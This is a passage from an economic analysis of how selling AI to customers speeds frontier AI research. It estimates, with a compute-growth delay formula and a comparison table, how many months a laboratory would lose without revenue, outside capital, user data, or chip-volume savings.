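All training compute is added to the largest training run, and a larger run lets AI perform a greater share of the tasks that people do at work. Compute for running models creates "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already perform. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to replace one person. The planner splits compute between training and running models to give people the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

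Extra inference can make up for a smaller training run, within limits. *GATE* represents this as:

capability reached = largest training run × (extra inference)^(1/m)

Epoch AI puts m between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, running a model with 100 times the usual inference gives the same capability as a training run ten times as large. If the planner wanted 1,000 digital workers for a task that needs this capability, they would use as much compute as 100,000 working at the normal rate. Making the training run ten times larger would cut that inference compute by 99%.

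Large-scale use makes training more worthwhile, since the planner pays for training once and for inference with every use. A laboratory with a billion users saves more than one with a thousand when its model needs less inference. Deployment can therefore advance the frontier by making training more worthwhile, as well as by supplying money. Training also becomes more attractive as digital workers fill the easier tasks. Tasks in the economic model complement each other, so a million more digital bookkeepers add little if nobody can do the work their output supports.

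Epoch AI describes the result as an automation feedback loop, in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output allows more investment. But real laboratories don't share the planner's aims and receive only what customers pay, so they will tend to invest less than the planner would. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that chatbots are worth far more to users than their makers earn. Companies also don't collect all the benefits of their discoveries, and Epoch AI offers an optional setting that lowers investment in research to account for this.

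*GATE* also leaves out two of the channels through which deployment could help research. It has no separate role for data, so customers' conversations and coding sessions add nothing. Production experience also does not make chips cheaper in the model. Hardware improves when the planner spends money on research, and rapid expansion makes chips more expensive for a time.

### Whether inputs keep pace with revenue

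Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in output or revenue leads to a 1% rise in the compute and data that developers add each year. If compute and data rose by only 0.5%, both economic loops would be half as strong. In the example with the doubled revenue response, the total would fall from 1.35 back to 0.925.

Spending on research compute at the two leading laboratories has grown more slowly than revenue in the short run. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its spending on research compute rose about fivefold, or roughly 0.6% for each 1% increase in revenue. At OpenAI, the figure was about 0.4% between 2024 and 2025. These comparisons exclude compute that the companies had ordered but not received. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew about as fast as its run-rate revenue in the first half of 2026, so the assumption that spending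 grows one-for-one with revenue may be reasonable for Anthropic over a longer period.

A single laboratory can expand more easily than the whole industry because it can outbid other users for existing chips. In their argument about single companies, Cunningham and colleagues assume that a growing company doesn't change prices much. This assumption is hard to justify for buyers as large as OpenAI and Anthropic.

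*GATE* represents the difficulty of expanding quickly with a cost that rises faster than the number of chips added. In one version of its formula, the cost of a year's expansion is proportional to:

(1 + additions ÷ existing stock)^χ − 1

Epoch AI favours values of χ above 2. If χ is 2.5, adding twice the existing stock of chips in a year costs about 3.1 times as much as adding an amount equal to the stock. At that faster pace, a 1% rise in spending buys only about 0.56% more chips.

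However, this shortfall shrinks with time. The cost depends on the size of the expansion relative to the existing stock, so an industry that has doubled can add twice as many chips for twice the money. Such bottlenecks delay the loop but don't weaken it in the long run. A permanent limit would weaken it, and *GATE* includes one based on the heat that computers release. That limit is about 300 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could compute in a year, so it has no practical effect yet.

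Local opposition to data centres could matter much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. If opposition grows with the industry, money will buy less additional compute than the one-for-one assumption implies.

Old chips also need replacing. *GATE* assumes that hardware loses 30% of its capacity or value to wear and obsolescence each year. While the world's compute triples annually, replacements account for only about 13% of new chips. If growth slowed to 30% a year, replacements would account for half, and a larger share of customer revenue would go to maintaining existing capacity.

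The assumption is probably least accurate for customer data. Doubling Anthropic's sales would not double its useful training data, because the company does not train on business customers' data by default. If the company had agents build training tasks instead, the supply of data would depend mainly on how much compute the agents had.

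## The size of each channel compared with research compute

Sales revenue, user ratings and cheaper memory chips have no common unit, but each affects how soon a laboratory reaches a given capability. One can therefore compare them by how many months later the laboratory would reach that capability if it lost one channel and kept the others.

### From lost compute to lost time

Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows by a factor of g each year, and removing a channel divides it by k. The laboratory then reaches every level of research compute later than it otherwise would, by:

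delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If research compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so losing half of it (k = 2) causes a delay of six months. Dividing it by 10 causes a delay of 20 months. If research computing became 42% more expensive, the same budget would buy about 30% less of it (k = 1.42), and the delay would be three months. That 42% is the price rise estimated earlier for chip components in a world without serving.

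*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of deliberately slowing AI down, uses the same relation in reverse. In its scenario, compute quadruples each year and a laboratory normally spends half of it on making models more capable. If the laboratory waits a year before starting, it can follow the original research path with an eighth of its compute, reaching every milestone exactly a year late.

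Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The delay would be the same if research speed responded more or less strongly to compute, because the late laboratory has the same amounts of compute in the same order. This is useful, since nobody has measured that response well. But the formula treats compute as the only thing that advances research. If researchers keep learning while the chips are missing, the true delay is shorter.

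A laboratory that suddenly loses a channel falls behind gradually, because it keeps the models it has already trained. In Gan's equations, a laboratory whose research compute halves is 2.7 months behind after one year and 5.1 months behind after three, and the gap approaches six months.

### The growth rate

Fourfold growth is a reasonable value for g, although the best evidence for it concerns total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Based on other analysts' forecasts, it also suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals would each grow about fourfold in 2026.

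Research compute can grow faster or slower than a company's total compute. OpenAI's research share fell from about three quarters of its compute spending to half in 2025, so its research compute probably grew only about threefold that year. Anthropic's spending on all compute rose 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. These figures are in dollars, and the number of chips may have grown at a different pace. With g = 3, every delay below would be 26% longer, and with g = 5 it would be 14% shorter.

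A one-off loss of compute causes a delay that eventually stops growing, but slower growth in compute causes a delay that keeps getting longer. If a laboratory's research compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, the laboratory falls another six months behind each year and is 18 months behind after three years. A smaller slowdown is already plausible for reasons unrelated to customers. If the leading laboratories ran out of other users' chips to take over, and their compute only tripled each year like the world's total, that would add two and a half months of delay each year.

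### Low and high cases

The table applies the formula to each channel with g = 4. A negative delay means that the laboratory would progress faster without the channel.

| What disappears | k, low case | k, high case | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained revenue | 1.00 | 8.33 | 0 to 18 |
| Outside capital attracted by sales | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0 to 18 |
| User data | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0 to 0.8 |
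| Savings from chip volume | 1.07 | 1.25 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| Competition for chips | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.4 to −6 |

For retained revenue, the low case is OpenAI in 2025, whose sales left nothing for research. The high case is Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when the revenue left after all other costs could cover 88% of the research compute bill. Losing that revenue would leave enough to pay for 12% of it, so k is 1 ÷ 0.12. Both cases assume that investors neither replace the lost money nor withdraw their own. Near the top of the range, small errors in the share change the delay a lot. A share of 80% would give 14 months, and 95% would give 26.

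Anthropic's positive cash flow in those six months also suggests that customers were paying for most of its research, although the company attributed part of the improvement to when customers paid it and when it paid suppliers (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, 2026).

The range for outside capital is based on OpenAI in 2025, when its research compute cost about $8 billion and sales paid for none of it. The low case assumes that investors would have supplied that money to a company without customers, so the delay is zero. The high case assumes that OpenAI could have raised only $3 billion, as Ilya Sutskever's SSI did, and would have had to make it last three years. It would then have had $1 billion a year, an eighth of what its research compute actually cost. If OpenAI had spent the full $3 billion in one year, the delay would have been eight and a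 half months. The high case is probably too pessimistic, since there is no sign that SSI tried to raise as much as OpenAI did.

User data has no equivalent in compute, so the table uses the cost of replacing it. Ordinary ratings are so cheap to buy that the low case rounds to zero. In the high case, a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on paid experts to replace the data, roughly what Surge AI reportedly earned from all its clients in 2024. Taking that money from a research compute budget of $11.9 billion a year, Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, would cut research compute by 8%.

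Replacement cost is a weak measure because it assumes that a laboratory can buy something equally good. Nobody knows, for example, what it would cost to recreate Cursor's records of programmers' work. Cunningham and colleagues also found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Anthropic reached the frontier with little data from ordinary chats, which is better evidence that this channel is small.

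The entries for chip volume come from the earlier estimate that computing would cost 7% more if chip designers passed on only their extra costs, or 25% more if they also kept their percentage margins. The entries leave out the research that suppliers pay for with their profits. If chips' performance per dollar improved by only 30% a year instead of 49% because suppliers had less money for research, the delay would grow by just over a month each year. Within two years, this growing delay would matter more than the one-off rise in cost.

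Competition for chips is the only negative entry. Its low case is the 5% loss of computing estimated earlier for a laboratory that rents a fifth of its chips at current prices. The high case assumes that research takes over the half of OpenAI's compute that served customers in 2025, and that somebody else pays for it. The full six months is very unlikely to materialise. In Gan's equations, a laboratory whose research compute suddenly doubles is only about three months ahead after a year, and suppliers would soon build fewer chips if they had no customers to serve.

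Adding the delays for revenue and outside capital can be misleading. Each research dollar came from either a customer or an investor, so it belongs in only one of the two rows. The 18-month delays in those rows describe different companies in different years, so their sum would be a delay that neither company faced. Adding can also understate the loss. If sales pay for half of a laboratory's research and investors attracted by those sales pay for another quarter, removing only the sales revenue causes a delay of six months, and removing only the investment causes a delay of two and a half months. Removing both leaves a quarter of the budget and causes a delay of a year, which is longer than the two separate delays added together.

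### What investors would have done

The ranking in the table depends on an assumption about how much investors would have paid without revenue. If they had replaced half of Anthropic's lost revenue in early 2026, the delay would fall from 18 months to five. If they had replaced nine tenths, it would be less than a month. Above about 77%, chip volume in its high case would matter more than revenue. If investors had replaced all of it and also kept funding OpenAI, the two largest rows would fall to zero. The remaining channels would then add up to less than three months, and competition for chips could outweigh them.

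Investors have supplied most of what laboratories spend, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so they are clearly willing to fund research before customers do. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their spending on larger training runs if the investments don't produce revenue, which would substantially slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

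Both can be true, because investors in a company with no customers yet, such as SSI, can still hope for a product. If there were never going to be any deployment, they would have no such hope, and the money would have to come from governments, philanthropists or companies that use the models themselves. So investors might plausibly replace most of the revenue lost in one year, but very little of the revenue lost over a decade.

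Investors would also need to pay more each year. If they gave a laboratory the same sum every year, its research compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 49% a year. Compared with fourfold annual growth, the laboratory would fall another eight and a half months behind each year, or 17 months after two years. Revenue may therefore matter more for letting the research budget grow than for sustaining it at today's level.

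These delays apply to a single laboratory, and the frontier would be delayed less if another laboratory were close behind. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google DeepMind trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with agents but was still competitive. If Google DeepMind were six months behind and kept its pace, the frontier would be delayed by only about six months even if both leaders stopped. Google could afford to keep that pace, but it might choose not to if it had no AI customers or rivals to catch.

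### Published estimates of a slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) connects research compute to METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes half of the time. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves as laboratories use more compute for experiments. If the time horizon and research compute have both grown at steady rates, those rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves that of the time horizon.

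This agrees with the delay formula, but it isn't independent support, because both treat compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also find that if a laboratory's staff keeps growing as before, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Applying their numbers to a one-off loss of compute, with compute growing fourfold and staff 1.6-fold a year, shortens the delay by about 14%. Losing half of research compute would then cause a delay of a little over five months instead of six.

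They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with a similar slope in both families. A tenfold increase in training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

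Their forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models that can complete month-long tasks half of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays are far longer than any in the table because growth stays slow for years. The table therefore probably understates the loss if deployment pays for the growth of research budgets and not just their current size.

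Limits on construction could cause a similar slowdown even with plenty of customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to build a computing cluster. This delays the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Some of the growth that customers pay for might therefore arrive too late to help, and losing those customers would then have a smaller effect than the formula implies.

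A later post on the forum LessWrong, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that after a sudden tenfold cut in compute, progress between two capability milestones would take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. With a tenth of the training compute, a laboratory needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and it can run fewer experiments to find them. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of a laboratory's coding, progress would take about five times as long.

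The post compares two laboratories whose compute stays frozen, whereas the formula's 20 months for a tenfold loss assumes that compute keeps growing. The smaller laboratory takes 24 months to make progress that would have taken four, so it has already lost 20 months by then, and it keeps falling further behind. The two results are compatible, and they differ because the delay depends heavily on growth in compute.

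The sixfold figure comes from a modified version of a forecasting model described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its makers say that only some of its values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so it can't improve the table's estimate for user data.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score used in the previous section, allows a rougher check. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that halving training compute lowers the score by about 4.5 points. If training compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the score should rise by about 16 points a year. Halving training compute would therefore set progress back by a little over three months if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and by nearly seven if the lost compute also eventually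 halved algorithmic efficiency. The formula's estimate of six months is near the top of that range.

These estimates would be too high if researchers could easily make up for missing compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that limited compute need not stop AI from speeding up its own software research until a late stage. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) provides the only direct measurement, which is inconclusive. Research labour can readily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest models.

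If labour is a good substitute for compute, losing chips causes less delay, and the entries for chip volume and competition shrink the most. Those for revenue and capital would shrink less, because that money also pays for the researchers and AI systems that would have to make up for the missing compute.
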